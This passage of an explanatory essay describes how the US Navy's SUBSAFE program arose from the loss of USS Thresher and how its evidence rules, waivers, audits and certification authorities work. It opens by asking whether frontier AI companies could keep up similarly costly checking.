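# SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors: how two US Navy programs kept costly checking intact, and whether AI labs could do the same

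## What are the two programs, and how was USS Thresher lost?

SUBSAFE, the United States Navy's Submarine Safety Program, exists to keep seawater out of submarines and to get a submarine back to the surface if water comes in. The Navy created it in 1963, after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard. A submarine may operate without restriction only after officials have reviewed recorded evidence that the parts that keep water out and help it resurface meet the program's requirements. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who then had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

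Naval Reactors, now a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for every nuclear propulsion plant in the fleet, from design to disposal. It approves each reactor and inspects it in service. Admiral Hyman Rickover directed it when Thresher sank. Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, argues that the disaster greatly increased Rickover's influence because he used the congressional hearings to present his own system of engineering standards and quality control as the model for all submarine work.

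Checking on this scale is expensive and slow every year, and its success is hard to see, so people tend to cut it. McKnight (2019), in *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*, reports Sullivan's description of the usual cycle. A tragedy produces a safety culture, but after a couple of generations of managers, nobody in charge has lived through it. They grow complacent, and another tragedy follows. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors look like exceptions. Both have kept expensive checking in force for decades, and according to Orzalli, in *SUBSAFE Program*, analysts of both space shuttle disasters used SUBSAFE as a safety standard. What kept the checking in place, and could companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) do the same? Those companies also have to decide how long to delay a product for testing while competitors press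 ahead.

### Test depth and silver brazing

A submarine's crew lives inside the pressure hull, a steel shell strong enough to withstand the pressure of the sea. Test depth is the greatest depth at which the Navy allows a given submarine to operate. The designers of Thresher's class set the depth at which the hull should collapse at 1.5 times the test depth. The crew dives by letting seawater into the ballast tanks. In an emergency, the crew can surface by "blowing" the tanks, which means releasing compressed air from storage bottles to push the water out. A nuclear submarine can also point its bow upward and drive to the surface, as long as the reactor is making steam.

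Thresher, the first of its class, could dive much deeper than earlier boats. Open sources put its test depth at 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for other American submarines built after the Second World War, according to Jim Bryant, a retired captain who commanded a boat of the same class and has written about the loss for the U.S. Naval Institute. At 1,300 feet, the water pressure is about 580 pounds per square inch. Any pipe that carries seawater inside the hull, and every joint in it, has to withstand that pressure.

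Many of those joints were silver-brazed, meaning that a fitter melted a silver alloy, which flowed into the gap between pipe and fitting and sealed it. Brazing was cheaper, easier and faster than welding, and as strong when done properly. But nobody could see from outside how far the alloy had spread, and poor joints sometimes passed a pressure test and failed later. In November 1960, a 5-inch joint on USS Barbel gave way at about 650 feet, according to the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963). An ultrasonic test that could measure the bond came into use only in early 1962, after the yard had finished building Thresher.

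By then, Rickover had changed the requirements for the nuclear systems, which were his responsibility. After a faulty silver-brazed joint failed in a one-inch line aboard Thresher in May 1961, he required welds in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. Thresher's non-nuclear systems still had brazed joints when it went to sea.

### The loss as the Navy reconstructs it

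Thresher's first year of service included underwater explosions set off to test its resistance to shock. It then spent nine months at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for repairs and alterations. It left on 9 April 1963 and met its escort, the rescue ship USS Skylark. At 7:47 the next morning, about 220 miles off the New England coast, it began a deep dive.

The Navy thinks that one or more silver-brazed joints failed at test depth and let seawater into the engine room. The court of inquiry estimated that the opening was two to five inches across. In Sullivan's account, the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical components and the reactor shut down, leaving Thresher without the power to drive upward. The crew still had the ballast tanks, which they could empty with compressed air. But the air cooled sharply as it expanded,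 and moisture in it froze in the piping and restricted the flow. The tanks emptied too slowly to offset the water still coming in.

At 9:13 Skylark's crew heard over the underwater telephone that Thresher was "experiencing minor difficulties", had an upward angle and was trying to blow its ballast tanks. Two garbled transmissions followed. At 9:18 the Navy's seabed hydrophones recorded a noise consistent with an implosion.

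There is good evidence that ice blocked Thresher's air system. When the court ordered a long blow of the tanks on a sister ship, USS Tinosa, ice blocked and burst the strainers in the air line within about thirty seconds. The failed joint is an inference, and the court itself warned that "conjecture may be stretched too far and become accepted as fact". The court's figures also show how little time a crew had to respond to flooding. At 700 feet, little more than half of Thresher's reported test depth, a two-inch hole lets in 7.9 tons of water a minute, and the drain pump could remove only 1.1 tons.

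### What 145 joints can show

The joints became the leading suspect partly because some had failed tests at the yard. When Thresher arrived in July 1962, the arrival conference ordered a survey of the larger brazed joints in seawater systems. The survey covered only accessible, uninsulated joints and was to be done "on a not-to-delay vessel basis". In August the Bureau of Ships, then the Navy's engineering authority, called the problem urgent and told the yard to keep at least one ultrasonic team at work throughout the overhaul. By 29 November the team had tested 145 old joints and rejected 20 of them (13.8%).

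If 14% of about 3,000 joints were bad, the total would be 420. But this estimate is imprecise because the sample had only 145 joints. The standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 145), or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8.4% to 19.6%, or roughly 250 to 590 bad joints.

That interval assumes a random sample, but the team tested the joints it could reach without stripping insulation. Fitters may have brazed the cramped and covered joints less well, in which case 420 is too low. Inspectors rejected about 22% of the joints they tested on both USS Sculpin and USS Skipjack, which could suggest the same, but Captain John Guerry of the Portsmouth yard told the court that the Skipjack tests included 59 joints that had already failed another inspection. Half of those then failed the ultrasonic test. Among 109 Skipjack joints that his people chose "on a random basis", 18 were bad,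 or 16.5%. At that rate Thresher would have had about 500 bad joints, which is well inside the interval.

A joint could also be substandard without being close to leaking. The Bureau's standard required a bond over at least 40% of the joint. Before the shock trials, technicians had tested 115 joints in Thresher's hydraulic systems and found eight below the requirements then in force. The Bureau accepted six of those as they were, and all six survived the explosions. Bryant, in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, counts 3,326 joints of two inches or more, but his total includes joints in high-pressure air and hydraulic lines, which did not hold back seawater. The arithmetic suggests that Thresher very probably sailed with hundreds of substandard joints, but it cannot show that any of them failed.

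The terms of the survey matter as much as its result, because a check that is allowed only while it delays nothing will end as soon as it causes delay. This one began to cause delay when the easy joints ran out. On 29 November the yard's Quality Assurance Division asked whether to strip the insulation and carry on, and on 4 December management decided against it. The yard's commander knew, and Thresher's captain received a copy of the decision, but nobody told the Bureau of Ships or any operational commander above the captain. The overhaul then ran for another four months, which would have left time to test many more joints. Its completion date slipped five times, from 18 January to 11 April, and it took more than 100,000 man-days against an estimate of about 35,000.

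Schedule pressure was only part of the explanation. Bryant's reading of the testimony for the U.S. Naval Institute shows that many senior officers, including the yard's commander, believed a joint was sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to test depth, the shock trials and a pressure test. Guerry's people had tested more joints on Skipjack without any specific order, and a member of the court asked him why they had done so much worse on Thresher. He answered that on Thresher they had to identify and record each joint, and "they let paperwork bog them down". The court was unsympathetic and called the 13.8% rejection rate "a clear indicator that additional action was required".

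### Did the flooding come first?

Bruce Rule thinks no water entered Thresher until its hull collapsed. In 1963 Rule was the analysis officer for SOSUS, the Navy's network of seabed hydrophones, then highly secret, and he testified to the court. He set out his case fifty years later in a letter on NavSource, *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*. On his reading, the frequency of Thresher's main non-vital electrical supply became unstable at 9:09. At 9:11 that supply failed, the pumps that circulate coolant through the reactor stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. Attempts to blow the ballast tanks failed because of ice, and the submarine sank until its hull collapsed at 2,400 feet.

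The 9:13 message, which reported minor difficulties, supports Rule's account. During the inquiry, the court watched a jet of water at test-depth pressure strike electronic equipment in a dry dock, and recorded "tremendous force, spray, fog and noise". It is hard to imagine a crew in that situation describing its problems as minor, or being heard if it did. Rule adds that such a jet should have made the hull ring and that the hydrophones detected no such ringing, though he grants that this is negative evidence.

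Rule's timeline does not easily explain one recording, however. The hydrophones picked up what sounded like a ballast blow beginning shortly before 9:10, more than a minute before the electrical supply failed. If that reading is right, the crew was already trying to surface while the pumps were still running. In the court's most probable case, the crew was responding to flooding that began at about 9:09. Rule later gave another explanation, which starts with a different event from the one in his letter. According to the publisher's summary of his *Why the USS Thresher (SSN 593) Was Lost*, the crew had not compensated for the compression of the hull, so the boat was too heavy at test depth, and propulsion failed at 9:09, not 9:11.

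The pump evidence is also disputed. The court left open whether the pumps stopped, which would mean the reactor shut down, or the crew switched them to slow speed, in which case the submarine may have kept power for a while. Bryant, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020), reports that Rickover's staff dismissed the acoustic evidence, and that experts who had backed Rule then signed statements agreeing with Naval Reactors. Rule says that Naval Reactors pressured them.

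Naval Reactors had an interest in how the loss was explained, because a burst pipe in the engine room was the shipyard's failure, whereas a reactor shutdown raised questions about Rickover's own procedures. Those procedures required the crew to cut off steam to the engines after a shutdown, although Rickover testified that the heat left in the reactor could have made enough steam to reach the surface. Naval Reactors had a procedure for using that heat but approved it for general use only after the loss. Callaghan writes that Rickover seems to have convinced the court to remove its recommendations on reactor operation from the final draft. This doesn't show which failure came first, but it is a reason to be slightly less confident in the official sequence.

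Bryant tried to settle the matter by getting the records. He requested them in April 2019 and sued when the Navy produced nothing. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered the Navy to start releasing documents. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *1963* lists eighteen releases between September 2020 and March 2022. The public had previously seen 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony, by Bryant's count. The new material added much detail about the shipyard, the crew and the plan for the dive. For instance, the captain and his second-in-command had each been in post for three months and had no operational experience of deep-diving submarines, and no senior officer above them reviewed their plan.

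The files revealed less about the cause than Bryant had hoped. The acoustic chart that Rule showed the court is missing, and Rule said that the one the Navy released in its place was not the chart he had analysed. A batch released in 2021 drew attention because it showed that the crew of USS Seawolf, searching the day after the sinking, believed they had heard 37 sonar pings from survivors. The War Zone's *USS Thresher's Crew May Have Survived Many Hours After Its Disappearance* acknowledged in an update that the court had already considered and discounted those sounds. The U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) maintains that no evidence found since 1963 has clarified the cause.

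Bryant's team takes a position between these accounts. It considers major flooding unlikely and suspects that smaller leaks and poor trim made the boat too heavy to recover once the reactor had shut down. Some of those leaks may have come through untested brazed joints. The team thinks the deeper fault was nearly doubling the test depth without appreciating what that required in design, workmanship and procedures. This account seems the easiest to reconcile with both the calm message and the early ballast blow, though it too rests on inference.

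The order of events affects what SUBSAFE could have prevented. According to McKnight's report, Sullivan told an audience that the program covers flooding and recovery from flooding, but not electrical hazards. If the Navy is right about Thresher, SUBSAFE addresses both the first failure and the last, but if Rule's letter is right, it addresses the ice and not the electrical fault that came first.

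### From the inquiry to the program

The reform was probably broader because the Navy could not identify a single cause of the loss. Callaghan argues that the Navy therefore had to review design, construction, operation and overhaul together, and so found faults that a more focused investigation might have missed.

The court closed on 5 June 1963. Sullivan counts 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations in its report, although the signed record numbers 20 recommendations. Several findings concern management. Portsmouth was in some cases using specifications "as goals rather than requirements", and nobody at any level of the Navy had submarine safety as their sole responsibility. The court blamed no individual. It recommended that the Bureau of Ships make builders keep to the specifications, require them to get its approval for any waiver, and audit them more. It also recommended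 that the Navy consider setting up a dedicated organisation to analyse events bearing on submarine safety and share the information quickly.

The Navy created SUBSAFE that June, not quite two months after Thresher sank, and issued the criterion for certifying submarines on 20 December 1963.

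## What must be proved before a submarine may dive?

The Navy's December 1963 criterion set requirements for designing a submarine, certifying it when new and keeping it certified afterwards. Sullivan told Congress forty years later that the program still had this structure. The Navy must show from written records that the parts keeping the sea out meet their requirements, and must do so again whenever someone opens one for repair.

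Suppose, for example, that a shipyard replaces a valve in a pipe that brings seawater through the hull to cool machinery. At Thresher's reported test depth of 1,300 feet, the valve has to withstand about 580 pounds per square inch. The crew also has to be able to shut it to stop the flooding if the pipe bursts further inboard. The repair is hypothetical, but the rules and kinds of record in this example are the Navy's.

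### Which parts the rules cover

SUBSAFE's stated purpose is to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine is watertight and can recover from flooding. The word "reasonable" means this is not a guarantee. Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*, states the purpose a little more broadly, saying that the critical systems must let a crew both control a flood and recover from it. Eccles was then chief engineer of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys, engineers and certifies the Navy's ships and now does the work of the old Bureau of Ships.

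Besides the separate programs for fire, weapons and the reactor, the Navy has offices that deal with toxic materials, electric shock and exploding batteries. The chambers through which divers leave a submerged submarine also have their own certification. SUBSAFE does not check whether the submarine can do its job, so one with a broken sonar could in principle meet every SUBSAFE requirement. Sullivan calls any assurance that the submarine can do its job "a side benefit" of the program.

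Sullivan presents this narrow scope as a strength, and it probably is one. Applying the demanding rules below to every light fitting and bunk would be very expensive, and people would soon start ignoring the rules. But the rules don't cover a hazard outside the list, however dangerous it turns out to be.

The list is called the SUBSAFE boundary. According to NASA (2002), which studied the submarine program for ideas to use in human spaceflight, it includes the pressure hull and its supporting structure, the systems and components that contain or touch seawater, and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. The program's manual defines the boundary in words, and "boundary books" show it in diagrams for each class of submarine, so someone planning the valve job can look up the valve and see that it is inside the boundary.

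Some jobs fall on the boundary of what SUBSAFE covers, for instance where a covered pipe meets one that isn't covered. NAVSEA's *Change Synopsis D4*, a list of amendments to the manual for maintaining ships in service, requires the people doing such a job to treat all of it as SUBSAFE work.

### What counts as evidence

The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside the boundary. For the valve, this means the drawings specify a valve that can do the job, the metal is the alloy in the drawings, workers made and fitted the valve by the required methods, and it passed its tests. NASA found that the Navy generally tells its contractors how to do the work as well as what to achieve, and that a contractor who prefers another method must get it approved first.

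Three practices are meant to produce a valve that passes. The first, which the Navy calls work discipline, requires everyone who works on the submarine, including planners and buyers, to know whether SUBSAFE affects their task and to comply if it does. The second, material control, means getting the correct part into the correct place, starting with the purchase contract. The third, documentation, covers the records people make as they work and the drawings and boundary books that the Navy keeps current for the submarine's whole life.

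The Navy calls those working records objective quality evidence. NASA defines this as a statement of fact, in numbers or words, about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. A signed record that a valve held the required pressure for the required time, with the gauge and date, meets this definition, but a statement that the best fitter installed the valve does not, even if it's true and the fitter has never made a mistake. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work without such evidence, no matter how skilled the worker or how good the result.

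This rule reverses the assumption that Portsmouth's managers made about Thresher. They treated its untested joints as sound because nobody had shown that they were bad. If the Navy had required ultrasonic evidence for each joint, the roughly 2,855 untested ones would have counted as uncertified until someone tested them, which would have delayed the submarine.

Under SUBSAFE, a reviewer checks whether a valve meets its requirement and whether a record proves it, which is simpler than estimating how likely the valve is to fail. Probabilistic risk assessment relies on such estimates, adding up the likelihood of each failure. NASA observed little use of it at Electric Boat, one of the two companies that build the Navy's submarines. Managers can argue much more easily about whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 than about whether a record exists.

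SUBSAFE's evidence can only be as good as the requirement behind it. A full set of honestly completed pressure-test forms would have been enough to certify the silver-brazed joints that later failed. The paperwork can show that people took deliberate steps to meet a requirement, but engineers have to judge whether it is the right requirement.

### The records behind one valve

After the Navy has certified part of a submarine, any work that changes or might change the approved configuration inside the boundary must go through re-entry control, a procedure for opening the part, working on it and restoring it. Sullivan calls re-entry control the "backbone" of keeping a submarine certified. The people who authorise, do and certify the work must each sign for it. On a new submarine, re-entry control starts during construction, as soon as a component has had its first inspection before testing.

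Much of the paperwork exists before the submarine arrives. NASA reports that planners had to write, review and authorise every task instruction for the first sixty days of a yard period in advance, so that they could catch mistakes while the valve was still on a shelf. The file for the valve would then build up roughly as follows:

1. The purchase contract, in which the buyer writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the order.
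2. The supplier's inspection and test records.
3. The receipt inspection record, in which the yard confirms that it got what it ordered. At Portsmouth, inspectors also test the metal, and for critical material this can mean a full measurement of its composition.
4. The markings that identify the valve as certified material while it is in storage. Just before installation, a worker can check these against a Navy database.
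5. The re-entry control form, which identifies the work and the standards it must meet, with the signature of the person who authorised it.
6. The written work instruction, in which the fitters enter data as they go.
7. A form for each weld, if the valve needs welding, with the welder's signature.
8. The forms for non-destructive tests, such as ultrasonic tests, which look for flaws without cutting anything open.
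9. The mechanical assembly record, which covers how the fitters put the valve together.
10. The hydrostatic test form, which records that the valve held water at the required pressure.
11. The operational test form, which records that it opened and shut properly.
12. Any waiver, if some part of the job departed from a requirement.
13. The signatures that close the re-entry. An independent reviewer first checks that the records are complete, and someone reviews the test documents for accuracy. At Portsmouth the quality assurance office signs last.

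The valve's records then become a small part of a much larger file. The yard and the government office that supervises it both state formally that the yard's work complies. NAVSEA's program manager for the submarine uses a checklist to collect the documents and presents them to a senior official, who decides whether the submarine may go to sea for trials. A second review follows the trials, and the submarine may operate without restriction only after that review. The Navy keeps the evidence for the rest of the submarine's life, partly so that auditors can pick a valve like this one and trace it back to the contract.

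### When one form is missing

Suppose the fitters tested the valve and it held, but somebody then lost the hydrostatic test form. Even if several people remember watching the test, the reviewer can't confirm that the test documents are complete. Under the rules, nobody can then close the re-entry, and this part of the submarine stays uncertified.

The yard finds out about unfinished work fairly early. According to NASA, every workshop at Portsmouth has to certify before each big step, such as flooding the dry dock, that the work and testing needed for that step are complete or that the technical staff have waived them with management's approval. Portsmouth could ask for NAVSEA's certification audit when 95% of its re-entry packages were complete, but it had to close the rest before the submarine could return to unrestricted operations.

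The yard can look for the form, or retest the valve and fill in a new one. If retesting is impractical, it can ask for a waiver. A new form written from the fitters' memory would not meet the definition, as ordinarily read, because nobody else could verify what they wrote.

Repeating a test that the valve has already passed is a waste in this particular case. The argument for doing it anyway is that the official who certifies the submarine never saw the test and can't tell this yard from one where nobody did the test and everybody says they did. People are also most likely to ask for an exception when the submarine is late, which is when they are most likely to remember the test too favorably. A yard that knows it will have to repeat the test if the form is missing has a good reason to look after the form.

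### Who may allow an exception

Neither the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule nor the shipyard can waive a SUBSAFE requirement. They have to ask the technical authority, the engineers in charge of the requirements. NAVSEA gives individual experts formal authority over a defined technical area, and an expert who approves a departure from a requirement must identify the risks and make sure they are acceptable. NAVSEA's engineering directorate makes the final decision after discussion with the program manager and the safety office that audits compliance. Portsmouth's managers could stop testing Thresher's joints without telling the Bureau of Ships, but under SUBSAFE a yard that wants to omit a required test must notify, in writing, the people who required it.

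By 2002 NAVSEA had delegated some of this authority, allowing certain organisations, including Portsmouth, to decide on departures within specified limits. According to NASA, it did this for efficiency and to manage with a smaller staff. This is a sensible way to handle trivial departures, but it means that budget pressure had changed who makes some decisions, even though the requirements stayed the same.

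A waiver can also limit what the submarine does, most obviously how deep it may dive. Pressure rises in proportion to depth, so a valve that must withstand 580 pounds per square inch at 1,300 feet faces only about 290 at 650 feet. In 1963, the Navy limited the depth of every submarine in the fleet until it understood more about Thresher. If engineers doubted the new valve but had no reason to think it would fail in shallow water, they could let the submarine sail with a similar limit and replace the valve later.

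Requesting a departure from specification does not authorize it. NAVSEA's *Change Synopsis* states that the Navy must decide every such request on a submarine before the ship gets underway. An approved waiver then becomes part of the objective quality evidence, so anyone who opens the file in ten years can see that the valve departed from its requirement.

NASA's team concluded that the Navy made minimal use of waivers. That is encouraging, but the team spent about three months on visits and briefings hosted by the Navy, which also reviewed the report for accuracy.

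### Inspections between overhauls

A complete file shows the valve's condition on the day the yard closed the job, but not any later seawater corrosion or seal wear. In its first years SUBSAFE had no separate program of periodic inspections to check for such damage, and the Navy discovered the gap because somebody asked for more time.

In 1969 the Navy received a request to let USS Queenfish, a nuclear attack submarine, operate for one more year before its overhaul. *SUBSAFE*, a briefing for NASA managers (Lloyd, 2006), reports that the tests and inspections that followed gave "surprisingly poor" results. The Navy decided that its controls were not robust enough and added the periodic inspection program for the whole fleet.

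The program's official name is Unrestricted Operation/Maintenance Requirement Card, or URO/MRC. Each card sets out when, where and how to carry out an inspection or test, how much to examine, what result is acceptable, how often to repeat it and how to report it. The crew can do some of these inspections and a repair facility near the submarine's base can do others, but some require a shipyard. NAVSEA tracks them all to make sure nobody misses one and the results meet the requirements.

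If an inspection lapses, NAVSEA can forbid the submarine to submerge unless it grants a waiver. As with the lost test form, the new valve might be in perfect condition when its inspection falls due, but the Navy no longer has current evidence of that. This restriction gives the program its force, because a submarine that can't submerge is of little use. A submarine can also lose its permission to dive while waiting for a shipyard, as several attack submarines have.

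Inspections are required, but maintenance intervals can change. The Navy's submarine maintenance planning office, which administers the cards, has used reliability data from several submarine classes to replace what NASA calls "ultraconservative" maintenance plans from the late 1960s. The office saved money by using records to show that some work could safely happen less often, which is a better reason to relax a plan than a busy shipyard schedule.

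### How the rules have changed

SUBSAFE's requirements are strict for anyone working on a submarine, but the Navy has changed them often. It changed the original criterion 37 times in the first 11 years. In December 1974 it put the requirements and all those changes into a single manual, which Sullivan said was still the program's formal base in 2003. NAVSEA's *Joint Fleet Maintenance Manual* (2025), which applies SUBSAFE's requirements to submarines in service, also keeps changing. Its Revision D received its fifth change in June 2025.

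"Non-negotiable", Sullivan's word for the requirements, therefore means that nobody can bargain over them during a job. A welder who thinks a rule is pointless must still follow it, but can try to get it changed through the usual process. While designing the Virginia class, which had to be affordable at low production rates, NAVSEA and its contractors similarly looked for ways to save money on the safety requirements without changing their intent or weakening them, such as approving a contractor's own process where it was equivalent.

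The Navy has also redrawn the SUBSAFE boundary. Sullivan says it did so because submarines had become better at recovering from flooding and because the Navy had introduced a disciplined way to identify and control material. Both reasons suggest that the boundary shrank, at least in places. If a submarine can survive a bigger leak than before, a small pipe whose failure could once have sunk it may no longer need full SUBSAFE checks.

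This is reasonable engineering, but it relaxes the rules less visibly than a waiver, which leaves a record of one departure on one submarine. A part outside the boundary needs no waiver. The Navy has a standing committee, the SUBSAFE Steering Task Group, decide where the boundary lies, so a program manager who is short of time cannot change the boundary alone.

### When a computer steers

Steering and diving gear matters to SUBSAFE because a crew may have to drive the submarine up to escape from flooding. On older submarines, the crew controlled this gear through hydraulics. The Seawolf class, designed towards the end of the Cold War, put computers between the crew and the gear, an arrangement called "fly-by-wire" after similar systems in aircraft. Seawolf's crew could disconnect the computers and go back to hydraulics. The Virginia class was the first to rely primarily on fly-by-wire.

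Ship-control software is harder to certify by testing than the valve. A pressure test puts the valve under the load it will meet at depth, and if it holds, engineers have good reason to expect it to hold again. But software can pass thousands of tests and then fail on a combination of inputs that nobody thought to try. NAVSEA set up a team to work out what could count as a basis for certifying the software.

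The team studied how the software interacted with the systems inside the boundary and wrote ten rules for the control of critical functions, including flood control, manoeuvring and the emergency blowing of the ballast tanks. The overarching rule was that software must never be able to override the crew's control of the submarine. This is a clever approach because engineers can check who has final control of the steering without proving that every line of code is correct. It works only if the crew notices the fault and has time to act, and a fast submarine near its test depth may not have much time.

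Evidence about the code was still needed despite the rule about control. The ship specifications Electric Boat received contained little or nothing about software, so it wrote its own software specifications and passed them on to suppliers. It required each supplier to provide a development plan covering quality assurance and testing, asked for a hazard analysis, and stationed its own staff at suppliers' sites. Its engineers also analysed the software's requirements and design, and any changes to them. Navy laboratories independently checked the critical code, but they worked as part of the ship-control team and did not report separately to more senior managers.

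NASA called the approach comprehensive and conservative but said it was still evolving. NAVSEA had started a survey of how the aviation industry assures its software but had not yet used the results. NASA also thought Electric Boat's way of organising software assurance was vulnerable to staff changes. The maintenance manual now lists fly-by-wire alongside SUBSAFE as a regular training subject, and NAVSEA's list of changes sets a maximum of twelve months between sessions on either.

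## Who checks the work, and who can refuse to certify it?

By the end of an overhaul, the shipyard has written most of the evidence that it did the work properly, and it also wants the submarine out of the dock. The Navy therefore has other people check the evidence, and several of them can refuse to certify the submarine.

### Three offices at headquarters

NAVSEA divides responsibility among the program managers, the technical authority and the safety office. The safety office runs SUBSAFE from day to day and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work. The Navy has audited this work since 1963 but created the office only in September 1985. In 2002, according to NASA, the reporting lines were as follows:

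| Office | Reported to | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Program managers for new submarines | Program Executive Officer for Submarines, then an Assistant Secretary of the Navy | Can hold back the certification package, but cannot waive a requirement |
| Program managers for submarines in service | Deputy Commander for Submarines | The same |
| Technical authority | Commander of NAVSEA | Can refuse a waiver or refuse to agree to certification |
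| Safety office | Deputy Commander for Submarines, then the Commander of NAVSEA, then the Chief of Naval Operations | Can issue findings that the yard must resolve, or refuse to agree to certification |

The arrangement is meant to stop managers from relaxing the rules to meet a deadline, by leaving that decision to engineers who aren't responsible for the deadline. The safety office's funding is also hard to cut. NASA's explanation was "no certification, no submarine", so cutting too much would delay the submarines.

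The three were less separate than Sullivan suggested when he told Congress that they were organisationally independent. The safety office and the program managers for submarines in service worked for the same deputy commander. In 2002 that deputy commander, Rear Admiral Phil Davis, was also the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, so he was in charge of building new submarines, maintaining those in service and auditing both. The technical authority was outside his command, which probably made it the most independent of the three.

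The August 2023 edition of the SUBSAFE manual still puts a deputy commander of NAVSEA in charge of the program, and the director of the safety office still works under that deputy, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026).

But the Navy is now reorganising how it buys and maintains ships. It has created nine "portfolio acquisition executives", including one for undersea systems. Smith (2026) reports in *Navy Establishes Aviation, Mission Systems, Munitions PAEs in Acquisition Reform Push* that each is responsible for a whole portfolio, including its technical, contracting and maintenance functions. NAVSEA is to hand over functions to the new structure so that systems reach the fleet faster, according to Jamison (2026) in *Navy Establishes PAE Maritime for Shipbuilding Oversight*. Submarine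 programs also got a manager who reports directly to the Navy's leadership. William Toti, who is performing the duties of under secretary of the Navy, helped set up that arrangement and wants a single executive to replace NAVSEA's conflicting lines of contracting authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again*.

SUBSAFE needs the people responsible for schedule and the people responsible for requirements to be able to disagree, even if having one boss makes sense when offices are quarrelling over contracts. If a portfolio executive also gained the power to waive SUBSAFE requirements, the person with the deadline could excuse a submarine from the rules. It is unclear whether the Navy intends this, as "technical functions" could mean anything from drafting specifications to approving waivers. One recent change separated responsibilities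 instead. Until August 2026 the same vice admiral commanded NAVSEA and ran the portfolio for industrial operations, and the Navy then gave the two jobs to different officers, according to Seapower Magazine's *Weeks Relieves Downey as Portfolio Acquisition Executive Industrial Operations* (2026).

### How the Navy handles dissent

The program manager presents the certification package in person and attests that the submarine's condition is satisfactory. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree with the package. Any of the three can stop the process until the others have resolved a problem to that person's satisfaction.

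The Program Executive Officer certifies a new submarine, and the deputy commander to whom the safety office reports certifies one leaving a long overhaul. Before approving the package, the certifying official must verify that everyone agrees, and must discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions. Because the decision can't go ahead without the engineer's office, an engineer with doubts about a weld doesn't have to find a way to interrupt it.

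This matters most for overhauls, where reporting lines offer less protection. In 2003 the technical representative in the room also came from the deputy commander's directorate, so both people who could refuse the package worked for the official about to sign it. They had formal authority to refuse, and the final say on technical requirements lay outside the directorate. But refusing still depended on their willingness to obstruct their own boss, which a rule can't guarantee.

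### One submarine's overhaul

Suppose the submarine with the new valve arrived at Portsmouth in 2002 for a modernisation period, which typically took 10 to 12 months. (Extensive maintenance on attack submarines now often takes 24 to 36 months, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO Critical of US Navy Saying Submarines Are Idle*.) The steps below are the ones NASA found there.

The yard audited itself first, in phases. Before the yard flooded the dry dock, its auditors examined the hull structure and the valves that keep the sea out, so they would have checked the new valve while it was still easy to reach. Before the yard tested the propulsion plant, they reviewed more than 100 sets of work instructions and traced the history of selected components in detail. The last internal audit covered a selection of sea valves, air valves and hull cuts, which are openings workers make in the pressure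 hull to move equipment and then weld shut.

The yard could ask for the safety office's audit once it had closed 95% of its re-entry packages. The threshold keeps headquarters from auditing a half-finished job, but the last 5% are probably the jobs that started late or went wrong, which an auditor would most like to see. If the yard had 1,000 packages, 50 could still be open during the audit. The auditors couldn't sample the finished records for those 50 because they wouldn't exist yet, and the yard might close the packages only after the auditors had left.

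The safety office's auditors checked a broad sample of the SUBSAFE work and inspected some of the installed equipment. They also did a vertical audit, in which they chose at least three critical components and traced each one's whole history. The components might be a hull cut, a valve in the emergency blow system and the trash disposal unit, which has to open to the sea. The auditors wrote each failure to comply on an audit card, and the yard had to resolve certain cards before the submarine could proceed.

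The "fast cruise" came next. The submarine stayed alongside the pier while the crew cut off contact with the shore and operated it as if it were at sea. Seven parties had to agree before it could start: the squadron, the ship, the shipyard, the program manager, the technical division, the safety office and the deputy commander. Sea trials followed, with scripted manoeuvres including steep climbs and dives.

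Many of the submarine's designers and senior managers routinely go on these trials, and so do shipyard workers. Seventeen of those who died on Thresher were civilians. A manager tempted to sign for a doubtful valve may think harder if he has to be on board when the submarine dives.

After the trials were finished and the remaining mandatory cards were closed, NAVSEA certified the yard's work to the fleet command that operates the submarine. That command then confirmed that everything the yard hadn't touched was still in order and reinstated the certification.

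An overhaul of less than six months doesn't get the headquarters audit. The yard's quality assurance staff and the fleet command audit the work, and the safety office checks that this system works only later, when it audits the whole yard. This saves a lot of effort on small jobs, but the length of a job is an imperfect guide to its danger. A yard could replace a sea valve in a two-month visit, and a faulty valve would let in just as much water as one installed during a long overhaul.

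### Tracing one component back

NASA compares a vertical audit to a core drill, because the auditors go straight down through every layer of records beneath one component. For the new valve they would ask:

- Who installed it?
- Who inspected the work?
- Where are the training and certification records of those people?
- Where are the valve's test data?
- Where are the records of its certification tests?
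- Who carried out the tests, and what were their qualifications?
- Who witnessed them?
- Where did the metal come from?
- Where are the results showing that this batch of metal resists cracking?

An ordinary check of the pressure-test form would show whether the recorded pressure was high enough. The vertical audit can also reveal that the person who signed the form had let a qualification lapse, or that nobody can trace the valve to the batch of metal listed in its paperwork. Each record has to agree with records kept by other people, some at other companies, so auditors are likely to notice accidental gaps and careless lies. NASA thought the audits also made people work more carefully, since nobody can be sure whose component the auditors will choose.

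### Auditing the organisations

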